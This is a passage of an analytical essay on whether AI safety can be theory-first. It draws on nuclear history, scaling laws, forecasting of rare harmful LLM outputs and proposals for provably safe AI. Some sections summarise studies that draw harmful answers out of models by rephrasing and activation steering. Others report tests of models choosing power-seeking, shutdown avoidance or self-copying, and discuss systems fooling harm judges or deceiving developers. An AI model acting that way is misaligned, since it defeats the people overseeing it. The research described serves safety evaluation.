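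The theory also covered how fast the reaction would grow. At k = 1.0006, the neutron population takes about 1,155 generations to double. A generation in a graphite pile lasts roughly a thousandth of a second, so if every neutron appeared immediately, the reaction would double about every second. But about 0.65% of the neutrons come out late, some of them many seconds after the nucleus splits. As long as k is less than 0.65% above 1, the reaction can't grow without these late neutrons, and their delay slows the doubling to minutes. Above that threshold, the reaction grows without them, faster than anyone can respond. Yudkowsky and Soares stress how narrow this margin is. Fermi knew about the threshold beforehand and kept k far below it.

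Some of their numbers are uncertain. They write that Fermi brought k up to 1.0006 and let the radioactivity double every two minutes for 28 minutes, which makes 14 doublings, or about a 16,000-fold increase. Fermi's own report, *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952), gives a doubling time of about one minute with all the control strips out. According to the Department of Energy's history, the pile ran from 3:25 to 3:53, but a footnote gives the official start as 3:36. In a 17-minute run, the radioactivity would increase about 360-fold if it doubled every two minutes, and about 130,000-fold if it doubled every minute. This uncertainty doesn't affect their argument, because Fermi expected exponential growth and got it.

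The more important figure, 1.0006, is the observed value for the pile as built, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account of the bomb project. Fermi did not derive it from theory before construction began, and his earlier estimates were somewhat off.

### What Fermi measured

The team made the estimates using small test piles, which were columns of uranium and graphite about eight feet square with neutron sources near the bottom. Neutron intensity falls exponentially with height, and the physicists used the rate of decline to calculate the k that an infinitely large pile of the same material would have. They got 1.03 and 1.04 for two mixtures containing uranium oxide, and 1.07 for one containing uranium metal. A real pile loses neutrons through its surface, so they also had to calculate how big it must be for k to reach 1.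 They planned a sphere of about 75 layers. In case that was too small, they hung a balloon-cloth tent around the pile so they could pump out the air, which absorbs neutrons.

They then built the pile one layer at a time. Every night they left a piece of indium foil near the centre, and the next morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. Let A be that activity and R the effective radius of the pile so far. If the material were only just good enough to reach k = 1 at infinite size, A would grow in proportion to R², and R²/A would stay constant. In better material A grows faster, and R²/A falls to zero at the layer where the pile can sustain a chain reaction. The readings below are Fermi's. The last column shows where a straight line through each reading and the one in the row above reaches zero.

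| Layers built | Activity A (counts per minute) | R²/A | Critical layer on a straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | |
| 29 | 221 | 229 | 49 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 49 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 53 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 56 |

The early forecasts put the critical point several layers too low, which is the safe direction, and they improve as the pile approaches that point. Fermi's own curve reached zero at about layer 56, and the team stopped at 57. He forecast the critical point very accurately days before the pile was finished, but he used measurements of the half-built pile.

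Fermi needed the theory to know that he should plot R²/A and what would happen once it reached zero, and he needed the foil measurements to find where zero was. He concluded afterwards that the measurements on the test piles had probably underestimated k by 0.003 or 0.004. That is excellent accuracy by most standards, but it is about half the margin of 0.0065 between a controllable reactor and a runaway one. The pile reached its critical size at about three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates called for. The last layer took k about 0.0006 past 1. At that rate, about ten more layers would have used up the rest of the margin with the control strips out, and the original plan had about eighteen more. The team would probably have caught this anyway, but also by measurement, because they pulled the strips out slowly and watched the counters.

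On the day of the experiment, Fermi worked the same way. George Weil, a young physicist, drew out the last control rod a foot or six inches at a time. At the first step, Fermi pointed to where the pen recording the neutron intensity would level off on the graph, and a few minutes later it did. He kept predicting the pen's movements correctly, and in mid-afternoon he said that this time it would keep climbing. He made each prediction before seeing the result, and each one tested the theory in conditions very close to those of the next step. So when he relied on the theory for a reproduction factor above 1, he was going only slightly beyond where he had just checked it.

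The precautions at the first reactor were quite serious, and Yudkowsky and Soares are unfair to them when they write that understanding averted disaster and "safety theater" did not. Any one of the cadmium strips could stop the reaction. Automatic rods would drop in if the intensity rose too high, a physicist stood by with an axe to cut the rope holding an emergency rod, and three men waited above the pile to flood it with a cadmium solution. In an appendix to Fermi's report, the engineers who built the controls explained that they had made the system so elaborate because of an "initial lack of knowledge" about the pile. One automatic rod slammed in before lunch because someone had set its trigger too low. Fermi wrote that an automatic device also ended the successful run, although according to the U.S. Department of Energy's history, he ordered the shutdown himself.

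Yudkowsky and Soares admit that Fermi could have been wrong. Some unknown effect might have appeared only once the reaction had grown thousands of times stronger, and raised k faster than anyone could push in a control rod. In that case, they think part of Chicago would be uninhabitable today, and they leave open whether he was right to take the risk. They also point out that the experiment couldn't have destroyed humanity. Chicago Pile-1 is a good model of how to use a theory to enter a new regime, but not of a problem that allows only one try, because Fermi could approach the dangerous point as slowly as he liked and back away from it.

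### A reaction the designers left out

Twelve years later, physicists in the same field had a much better theory and far more experience. On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its designers at Los Alamos had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Fallout spread over parts of the islands and onto a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

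The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. A neutron that hits lithium-6 produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily. The designers had allowed for this, but they treated lithium-7 as inert. A fast enough neutron breaks up lithium-7 too, which makes more tritium and frees another neutron. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, count this as a failure of the model rather than the theory, because the designers had the right general physics but left out an important reaction when they applied it to this bomb.

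In Chicago, the foils would probably have revealed an omission like this, because they recorded the combined effect of everything happening in the pile, including anything Fermi had forgotten. The designers of Castle Bravo could not set off a tenth of the bomb and measure the result, so they had to add up the reactions they knew about. The first test of a hydrogen device could not have revealed the mistake either, because that device did not use lithium. Weapons laboratories faced a similar difficulty when they later had to certify bombs without exploding them. Castle Bravo counts against the view that a mature theory is enough, but people without any theory of fusion could hardly have made a prediction at all, let alone one within a factor of four.

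### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

The damage from Castle Bravo was limited, but during the war the physicist Edward Teller had raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could ignite the whole atmosphere. The explosion might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei fused. If the fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air to the same temperature, the reaction could spread. The project's physicists satisfied themselves that this wouldn't happen and tested the first bomb in July 1945. The well-known report on the question, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, came out in April 1946, after three bombs had exploded, so it was most useful for judging larger ones.

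The three physicists compared the rate at which fusion adds energy to the hot air with the rate at which radiation removes it. The hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which give off radiation whenever nuclei deflect them. Air is largely transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes. The safety factor is the energy lost divided by the energy gained, and the reaction dies out if this ratio is above 1.

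To calculate the gain, they needed to know how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse, but nobody had measured it, so they deliberately overstated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that two nuclei fused whenever they came close enough to touch, which made each nucleus a target of about 2 barns (a barn is a unit of area used for nuclei). Later measurements suggest that the true area is below 1 barn. They also assumed that every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), although many would release less.

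Even on these assumptions, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints most of the report's summary, including this conclusion. The safety factor was in the thousands at lower temperatures, but it shrank as the air got hotter, to only about 1.6 at around 10 MeV (more than 100 billion degrees).

The physicists had deliberately exaggerated the danger, so the factor of 1.6 is less alarming than it would be as a best guess. They also thought that no bomb could heat a large enough region of air. The helium nuclei from fusion would fly about 57 metres through the air before giving up their energy, so a smaller hot region would lose too much of it. By the report's figures, heating a sphere of that radius to 10 MeV would take all the energy from more than a thousand tonnes of fissile material, whereas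 the first bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. The physicists thought that at most 1% of a bomb's energy could go into heating the air in this way. In a sphere that large, the escaping radiation would also collide with hot electrons on its way out and carry off still more energy.

However, they allowed that the atmosphere might have some "less simple mode of burning" that their calculation missed. They also warned that even a reaction that went out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere badly enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but recommended more work because the argument was complicated and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations".

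The ignition calculation is much closer than Fermi's pile to what the theory-first standard requires for superintelligence. The physicists had to decide about a regime they couldn't approach step by step, in which a mistake might kill everyone. Earlier explosions gave them little evidence about air at 10 MeV, because none had heated nearly enough of it. They relied instead on a theory that laboratory experiments had tested one piece at a time, and on pessimistic values for the missing pieces. That seems reasonable, but the designers of Castle Bravo also relied on a theory tested in pieces. They didn't use pessimistic values, but such values can only correct for unknowns that somebody has thought of.

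### The chance that the argument is wrong

The 1946 report gave no probability of disaster. Later physicists sometimes did give one for similar worries, such as the fear that a particle collider might create a black hole that swallows the Earth. Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider, once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, as *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts. Ord and colleagues explain why nobody should take a number like that at face value. It is the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. The overall probability is

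P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose a careful calculation puts the risk at one in a billion, or 10⁻⁹. Suppose also that one argument in a thousand of this quality contains a serious flaw, and that if this one does, the chance of disaster is 1%. Then

P(disaster) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻² × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

This is one in 100,000, ten thousand times the calculated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the physicists refined their calculation until the calculated risk was 10⁻¹², or even 10⁻⁴⁰, the total would still be about 10⁻⁵. To lower the total, they would have to make a flaw less likely or find another reason to think that a flaw wouldn't lead to disaster. The equation p = (1 − t)r, for tests that may not carry over to a stronger system, is the same formula with the first term set to zero.

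Ord and colleagues think that an estimate of one flawed argument in a thousand is, if anything, too low, even for serious science. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred medical papers if all of them got the scrutiny that the top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Physics may well do better than medicine, but a long argument can go wrong in many places. A key safety argument for an earlier collider at Brookhaven, in New York, took about thirty steps to conclude that the probability of one kind of disaster was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of operation. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3%.

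That argument did turn out to have a flaw. It relied on the fact that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the planets and stars we can see. But people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Two researchers noticed this five years after the collider started running. Their corrected estimate of the risk was lower, at less than 10⁻¹² a year, so the conclusion that the collider was safe held even though the original argument for it was unsound.

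The formula is also weakest here, because nobody has a good way of setting P(disaster | unsound), as Ord and colleagues admit, and the answer depends heavily on it. If the 1% in the example were one in a million, the total would be 2 × 10⁻⁹, only twice the calculated risk. So the formula doesn't show that colliders are dangerous, or that the bomb was. Nor is it a reason not to drop a pencil. As Ord and colleagues point out, nobody knows of a way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to. In 1942, people did have a mechanism in mind for igniting the atmosphere, and they were right to ask for a calculation.

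Some flaws are easier to find than others. Another physicist can catch an arithmetic error by redoing the calculation, and might have caught the missing lithium reaction by asking whether anyone had tested lithium-7 with fast neutrons. Lord Kelvin's mistake was harder to catch. In the nineteenth century he calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His figure was far too low because radioactive decay heats the rocks. Nobody had discovered radioactivity yet, so checking his work against the physics of the day would not have revealed the mistake.

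The best protection is a second argument that doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. If each has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The safety study of the Large Hadron Collider took this approach. It argued that any black holes would evaporate, that any which didn't would probably keep an electric charge, and that stable, uncharged ones would either take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The last argument rests partly on observation, so it doesn't depend on the theory of evaporation being right. The 1946 report also gave more than one argument, but all of them relied on much the same physics and the same picture of how a fire would spread, so a mistake in that picture could have invalidated several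 at once.

A theory therefore can't guarantee that its extrapolations are correct, however small a risk it predicts. Its forecast holds only if the theory is sound, and people need outside evidence to judge how likely that is. But an uncertain theory can still be worth relying on. In the worked example, a one in a thousand chance of a flaw left a risk of 10⁻⁵, well below the 0.1% threshold that B/(B + L) gives when the loss from failure, L, is a thousand times the benefit of success, B.

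Physicists in the 1940s could justify a fairly low estimate of the chance of a flaw because they had already tested much of the theory in laboratories. A new theory of how AI systems think would start without such a record. If researchers gave it a one in ten chance of being unsound, and a one in ten chance of disaster in that case, the risk of disaster would be at least 1%, even if the theory implied that disaster was impossible. They could lower that risk estimate by testing the theory on systems too weak to do much harm, if its predictions held.

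## Scaling laws and "learning mechanics": what the science of networks can already predict

Some researchers think a tested theory of neural networks is on its way, though it would explain how networks learn, not how AI systems think. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and twelve colleagues (2026) call it "learning mechanics", after classical and statistical mechanics. (Deep learning means training neural networks that have many layers.) The researchers agree with Yudkowsky and Soares about the present, writing that training large models is still "more alchemy than science", but they expect that to change.

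Yudkowsky and Soares say what a mature science of AI would let people do, but they don't describe the theory itself. Simon and colleagues do, which makes their proposal a direct test of the theory-first standard. The test is whether people would know enough to trust a superhuman system if everything Simon and colleagues hope for came true.

They set seven requirements for the theory. It should start from first principles, be mathematical, and make predictions that simple experiments can check. It should give a single account of the training process, the network's internal representations and its final weights, without trying to describe everything. It should also be intuitive, and useful to engineers, including as a foundation for safety work. Finally, it should be humble, by which they mean explicit about the conditions under which it holds, as physics textbooks are.

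They would also give up rigorous worst-case bounds, which hold for every input or situation in a stated class, in favor of accurate average-case predictions, which forecast what a system typically does. Physicists made the same choice with gases. The law PV = nRT gives the pressure of a gas from its amount, volume and temperature, without tracking individual molecules. This is safe for a gas because no single molecule can burst the tank, but a single answer from an AI system might do a great deal of harm.

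The preference is reasonable because classical learning theory supplied guarantees for simple systems, but large networks do much better than it can guarantee or explain. In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) describes the classical formula, in which the extra error on new data grows with the number of adjustable parameters and shrinks with the number of examples. By that formula, a network with a billion parameters should generalise badly, but in practice such networks generalise well. Researchers have proved worst-case bounds for some small networks, but a bound on a large network isn't useful if it allows almost any outcome.

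### Five reasons to expect a theory

Simon and colleagues point out that anyone who trains a network already knows the update rule and can record every weight at every step, whereas physicists had to infer the equations of motion from observations. Networks are still hard to understand because they are complex, but the paper gives five kinds of evidence that simple regularities underlie that complexity.

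Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. A deep linear network multiplies its input by one matrix after another, with none of the nonlinear steps that a real network has in between. In a two-layer version with suitable data and starting weights, the network learns each pattern in the data separately. If s is the strength of the pattern and a is how much of it the network has learned, then

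da/dt = 2a(s − a)

So a stays near zero for a while, rises steeply, and levels off at s. A pattern twice as strong takes roughly half as long to learn. Real networks are more complicated, but they also tend to learn simple things first.

Networks are also easier to analyse when theorists treat them as infinitely wide. This analysis revealed a "lazy" style of learning, in which the weights barely move, and a "rich" style, in which the network develops new internal features. In one experiment, researchers trained a network of 200 neurons to imitate a network of three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its neurons lined up with the three they were imitating, but when they multiplied it by 30, the neurons hardly moved. The loss fell in both cases, so it could not by itself distinguish rich learning from lazy learning.

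A third kind of evidence comes from simple laws that researchers found by measurement. One of them concerns the curvature of the loss. Take a single weight x and a bowl-shaped loss λx²/2, where λ is the curvature. With step size η, a training step changes x to

x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

If λ is above 2/η, the factor in brackets is below −1, and x overshoots the bottom of the bowl by more at each step, much as a reactor runs away once k passes 1. When researchers train a network on all its data at every step, the curvature in the steepest direction typically climbs to about 2/η (about 200 for a step size of 0.01) and stays there. Theorists can now explain that it stops climbing because the overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions. They can't yet explain why it climbs in the first place, except in simplified networks.

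The two remaining kinds of evidence are that theorists have worked out how to choose some training settings, and that very different networks often end up alike. For example, image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. If such similarities are common, a result about one network is more likely to hold for another, which would raise the probability t that tests on weak systems carry over to strong ones. But how similar two networks look depends a lot on how researchers measure similarity.

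### Predicting the loss of a large model

The best-known laws of this kind are scaling laws, which relate the final loss of a network to its size, its data, or the amount of computation (compute) that went into training it. For compute C, the usual form is

L(C) = aC^(−b) + c

The constant c is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly. The rest of the loss shrinks by the same proportion each time compute grows tenfold.

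Suppose three small training runs, each with ten times the compute of the one before, finish with losses of 3.000, 2.612 and 2.340. The improvements are 0.388 and 0.272, so the second is 0.70 times the first. If this pattern continues, all later improvements add up to 0.272 × (0.70 + 0.70² + …), or about 0.64, so the loss levels off at c ≈ 1.70. After four more tenfold increases in compute, the part of the loss above c will be 0.64 × 0.70⁴, or about 0.15. The forecast for a run with 10,000 times the compute of the largest of the three is therefore about 1.85.

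In this example b is about 0.154, a value that *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) gives for the removable part of the loss. The same survey finds that researchers who leave out the constant nearly always get an exponent of about 0.05. Fitting the last two runs in the example without a constant gives roughly the same exponent, and over a short range the two curves look alike. But extended by a factor of 10,000, the curve without a constant predicts a loss of about 1.51, which is lower than any network could reach if c is 1.70. Small measurement errors also affect the forecast, which would be 1.93 if the middle run had come out at 2.602 instead of 2.612. In practice, developers use more runs over a wider range of compute, which makes the fit much steadier.

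OpenAI made a forecast of this kind for GPT-4. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted the curve to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after the large run began, without using any partial results, and measured the loss on its own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI reports that the prediction was highly accurate but gives no figure for the error. It published the forecast together with the result, so outsiders cannot verify that the forecast came first. Still, this is a prospective prediction over four orders of magnitude, further than Fermi had to extrapolate for his last few layers.

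Developers have to measure the curve and assume it will continue, because they can't derive the prediction from theory. Nobody knows why the loss follows a power law, and nobody can reliably calculate the exponent from the data and the network's design. Simon and colleagues list this among their open problems.

At least one such curve could not have continued indefinitely. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gave an early law relating loss to compute, with an exponent of about 0.054, and another relating loss to the amount of data. Far beyond the models that anyone had trained, the two laws contradict each other, because the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows for the data that such a model would use. The researchers therefore expected their predictions to fail before that point, but they could not locate it precisely because small changes in the exponents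 move it a long way. Acknowledging limits like these is the kind of humility that Simon and colleagues want.

Theory has contributed more to the choice of training settings. The most important is the learning rate, the η in the training step. With the usual way of setting up a network, the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider, so engineers can't simply copy it from a small model. Theorists wrote the learning rate as

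η = η₀ × (width)^q

and asked which exponents, for this and for the size of the starting weights, would let an infinitely wide network keep learning new features. The answer is a recipe called μP. When researchers trained language models of several widths with it, the best value of η₀ stayed nearly the same, so an engineer could find it on a cheap narrow model and use it on an expensive wide one. The theory strictly covers only infinite width, and theorists are still working out why the recipe does so well at the widths that people use. But here they derived a rule for a regime in which they had not yet experimented, and the rule worked.

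### From loss to abilities

People care about the loss mainly as a guide to what a model can do, but the connection is rather loose, partly because of how people score abilities. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per step it succeeds about 11% of the time, and at 95% about 60%. The model's skill improves smoothly, but someone who only counts finished tasks sees almost nothing and then a sudden jump.

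OpenAI partly got round this by predicting the logarithm of the success rate, which changes more smoothly. It set aside the 15 hardest problems in a programming test, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded forecasts before GPT-4 finished training, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The forecast for one of the middle groups was very accurate. Most of the others were nearly as good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. On a different test, about judging decisions with hindsight, earlier models had done worse as they got larger. GPT-4 reversed that trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have predicted a decline instead of an improvement.

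These exceptions are common. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed existing data and found that performance on a task closely followed a simple linear law in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on some tasks begins to improve only once the loss drops below a threshold. A developer whose models are all above the threshold has no trend to extrapolate, and for most abilities nobody has a theory like Fermi's that predicts where the change will come.

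Researchers can predict a model's abilities better from its loss than from compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that the loss on the original training text corresponds closely to what a model can do, even when researchers change the model's size or design, as long as they keep the training data the same. This condition is a serious limitation for alignment, because developers change a model's behavior by changing its data. As Hoogland points out, current alignment methods are ordinary training methods applied to different data.

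### From typical to rare behaviour

The loss is an average over a huge amount of text, so it may barely change even when a network's predictions on rare text change a lot. Suppose one word in a million bears on how an AI would treat a chance to seize power. If a network became 150 times less likely to predict those words correctly, its average loss would rise by only about 0.000005, which nobody would notice.

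Direct tests can miss rare behaviour too, because they are small. Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, and users then send it billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict from a small test what would happen in a larger deployment. A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so a query that it has refused every time may still have some small probability of drawing out a harmful answer. The researchers estimated this probability for each test query and looked at how it grew towards the top of the ranking. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n reaches. They found that, for large n, it roughly follows

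−log Q(n) = An^(−s)

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in a hundred has at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing the harmful answer, and one in a thousand has at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, as the number of queries grows tenfold. If that pattern continues, the worst query in 100,000 should have an exponent of about 1.8, or about a 1.7% chance. A developer could predict this even if the chatbot refused every query in the test.

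To check the method, they had an AI model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these to predict the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

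The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so these errors would often make little practical difference. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a key piece of information. Those forecasts were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5.

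Jones and colleagues also tested something closer to values. They gave a model 100,000 sets of instructions about its job and personality, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option meant gaining power, avoiding shutdown, or copying itself elsewhere. On individual questions, their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. Where no instructions in the small test had made the bad choice more likely than not, the average error was 14 points. These results are encouraging, but they warn that a model's answers to such questions may not match how it acts.

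Measuring a small probability by brute force takes thousands of answers to the same query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The researchers altered the internal activity of a copy of the model so that it gave harmful answers more readily, collected answers from the copy, and weighted each one by how much less likely the original model was to write it. If the copy gives a harmful answer one time in five, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to write those answers, the original's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer is 1 in 10,000.

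Their results make ordinary safety tests look rather weak. When they posed 313 harmful questions to the open model Llama-3.1-8B and took its single most likely answer to each, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. After 10,000 attempts at each question, the model had answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. Wording also mattered. They had another AI model rephrase each question 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. For a question about spreading xenophobia, the chance that the model Phi-4 would answer harmfully rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rephrasing.

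Even so, Angell and colleagues could use their estimates from 30% of the rephrased questions to predict the worst risks in the other 70%. But they divided the questions at random, so both groups probably contained many versions of the same requests. Jones and colleagues likewise assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Both methods therefore forecast what happens with many more draws from the test distribution P, but not what happens under a different distribution Q, in which the AI has options it never had in the tests. Angell and colleagues also rely on another AI model to recognise harmful answers, and they note that a sufficiently strong misaligned system could produce harm that the judge overlooks. They tested single answers from fairly small models that did not reason at length first, so their results provide little evidence about an agent that works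 for days.

### How useful the theory has been

The AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan doubts that learning mechanics will amount to a theory of deep learning. In *Quick Paper Review*, Chan complains that theorists have mostly used their work to explain known phenomena and to produce more theory. Chan allows that μP is an exception, but thinks engineers could have found such recipes by experiment or with a very simple model. Chan also reports that engineers have said academic theories of this kind have not helped them with large language models. More seriously for safety, Chan sees no prospect that the theory will reveal the algorithms inside any particular network, let alone allow a rigorous audit of one.

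Simon and colleagues would accept much of the last point. They compare learning mechanics to physics, and leave the study of particular mechanisms to interpretability research, which they compare to biology. A third level, which they compare to psychology, covers a model's goals and personality. They expect the lower levels to help the higher ones, for instance by establishing when interpretability researchers can assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activity. That help would be valuable, but the theory-first standard is mostly about goals and personality, and progress in learning mechanics won't produce a theory of those on its own.

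Some critics complain that theorists have had decades and have failed. Simon and colleagues reply that the successful networks are recent, that many more people now work on the problem, and that major sciences usually take decades. They also answer the complaint that the theory covers only toy systems, arguing that partial theories can be useful long before anyone can explain a whole language model. Both replies are reasonable, and history partly supports them. Hoogland recalls that after a steamboat's boiler exploded at Norwich in 1817 and killed ten people, a parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests. Thermodynamics came decades later. But the committee learned from an explosion, and people can't count on learning from a failure when a problem allows only one try.

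One commenter on Chan's review argued that if such sophisticated mathematics can't explain modern language models, the explanation probably lies in the data, and researchers should build a theory of that. Chan replied that everyone already knew data mattered, because researchers had shown around 2016 that networks can memorise random labels, from which they can learn nothing general, and saw no reason to assume that a theory of data would be more useful. Simon and colleagues want both kinds of theory and list the structure of natural data as an open problem. Nobody yet has a theory that predicts from a set of training data what a model will value.

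The same commenter compared predicting the pressure of a gas with predicting whether metal will crack. Almost any large collection of molecules behaves like a gas under the right conditions, so physicists can predict its pressure without knowing the details. Whether a piece of metal will crack depends much more on the particular piece. A network's loss seems to be like pressure, but an AI's behaviour when it first has a chance to take control may be more like cracking. If so, a theory of averages would not predict that behaviour, however mature the theory became.

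### Which bar this science meets

| What people want to predict | What they can do now | Bar it comes closest to |
|---|---|---|
| How a simplified linear network learns | Calculate the whole course of training, under stated assumptions | Deductive proof |
| Good learning rates for wider networks | Derive a rule and transfer the setting from a narrow model | Cross-regime theory |
| The final loss of a large model | Extrapolate from runs with a ten-thousandth of the compute | Measured trend |
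| Particular abilities | Extrapolate some of them, with frequent surprises | Measured trend, often an unreliable one |
| Rare answers to familiar kinds of query | Estimate the probability, usually within a factor of ten | Estimated probability of failure, without a firm bound |
| Values in situations unlike the tests | Make no reliable forecast | None |

Even good forecasts of loss don't fully meet the weakest standard, which requires measured trends plus a safety margin. Fermi knew that his margin ended at about k = 1.0065. A developer can forecast that the next model's loss will be 1.85, but nobody can say at what loss a model becomes able to deceive its developers or overpower people, so the developer doesn't know how much margin is left.

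These successes show that some properties of networks can be predicted, and μP is a real but narrow example of the kind of theory Yudkowsky and Soares ask for. Critics therefore can't fairly say that the theory-first standard demands something impossible in principle. The problem for its advocates is that the most developed proposal for a science of networks is to predict averages and aggregates, which could succeed completely without showing whether a particular system would betray people. To forecast values, researchers would need either to use models' internals to tell apart two that behave identically in training, or to work out which one training is likely to produce. The persona selection model, which treats a chatbot's behaviour as that of a character learned from its training text, is an attempt at the second.

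## Proposals to prove AI systems safe

Some researchers hope to avoid forecasting an AI's values. They would let it act only when someone has proved that the results will be acceptable, whatever the AI wants. Yudkowsky denies asking for proof, but Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues ask for it in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), or for a firm numerical limit on the risk where nobody can find a proof. Its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most prominent AI researchers.

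Advocates of proving AI systems safe think testing alone can't justify enough confidence. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. Advocates would like AI to follow the example of civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with fewer than 0.4% per decade once engineers understood structures better. That comparison probably overstates the role of theory, since engineers also got better steel and had many collapsed bridges to learn from.

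### A model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that anyone can check, showing that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Take a robot cart in a warehouse. The world model states that the cart's sensor detects anything in its path from 10 metres away, that obstacles stand still, and that the brakes slow the cart by at least 4 metres a second every second. The specification is that the cart never hits anything. A neural network that nobody understands does the steering, but a simple program caps the speed at 8 metres a second and brakes as soon as the sensor detects something. At speed v and deceleration a, the cart stops within

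d = v²/(2a)

which here is 8 metres. The cart therefore stops 2 metres short of any obstacle, and the proof works even if the network would love to run someone over.

Now suppose somebody mops the floor, and the brakes slow the cart by only 2 metres per second every second. The cart needs 16 metres to stop, and it hits the obstacle. The proof contains no mistake, but one of its premises has become false. A specification can also have gaps. This one doesn't cover a box that slides off the cart and hits someone when it brakes.

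Dalrymple and colleagues would make the world model more cautious. If the model allows for braking as weak as 1 metre per second every second, the speed limit has to fall to √(2 × 1 × 10), or about 4.5 metres per second. The guarantee then covers the wet floor, but the cart's speed limit is nearly halved. Similarly, the model would list everything a person might do instead of predicting what they will do, and the verifier would have to show that the system is safe in every case.

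They grade each of the three parts by how much safety it would provide. The scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10, and they think strong guarantees need at least level 8.

| Level | What the verifier does | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no numerical assurance | Everything |
| 1–3 | Runs tests, from improvised ones to randomised templates | How the system behaves on other inputs |
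| 4–5 | Searches automatically for inputs that cause failures, at level 5 by looking inside the system too | Any failures that the search missed |
| 6–7 | Searches in a way that would eventually reach every input | How much is left after a finite search |
| 8 | Does the same, with a formula for how much it has covered | What happens in the part it has not covered |
| 9 | Establishes an upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero | Whether the world model and specification are right |
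| 10 | Does the same, with a proof short enough for people to read | Whether the world model and specification are right |

For a formal proof, they think level 9 is enough. A program of a few hundred lines can check the proof, so people only have to understand that program, not the proof itself. An AI that nobody trusts could therefore write the proof. This is a big advantage over most ways of using AI to make AI safe, which require people to trust the AI that helps.

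World models have their own scale, which runs from no model, through a black-box simulator trained on data, to a model formally derived from the laws of physics. The top grade requires no model because the system is safe in every possible world. Specifications range from none to one that completely captures everything people might want. A high grade on one scale doesn't make up for a low grade on another. If a level 9 verifier were combined with a black-box simulator, its proof would be perfect but would apply only to the simulation.

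### The premises of the proof

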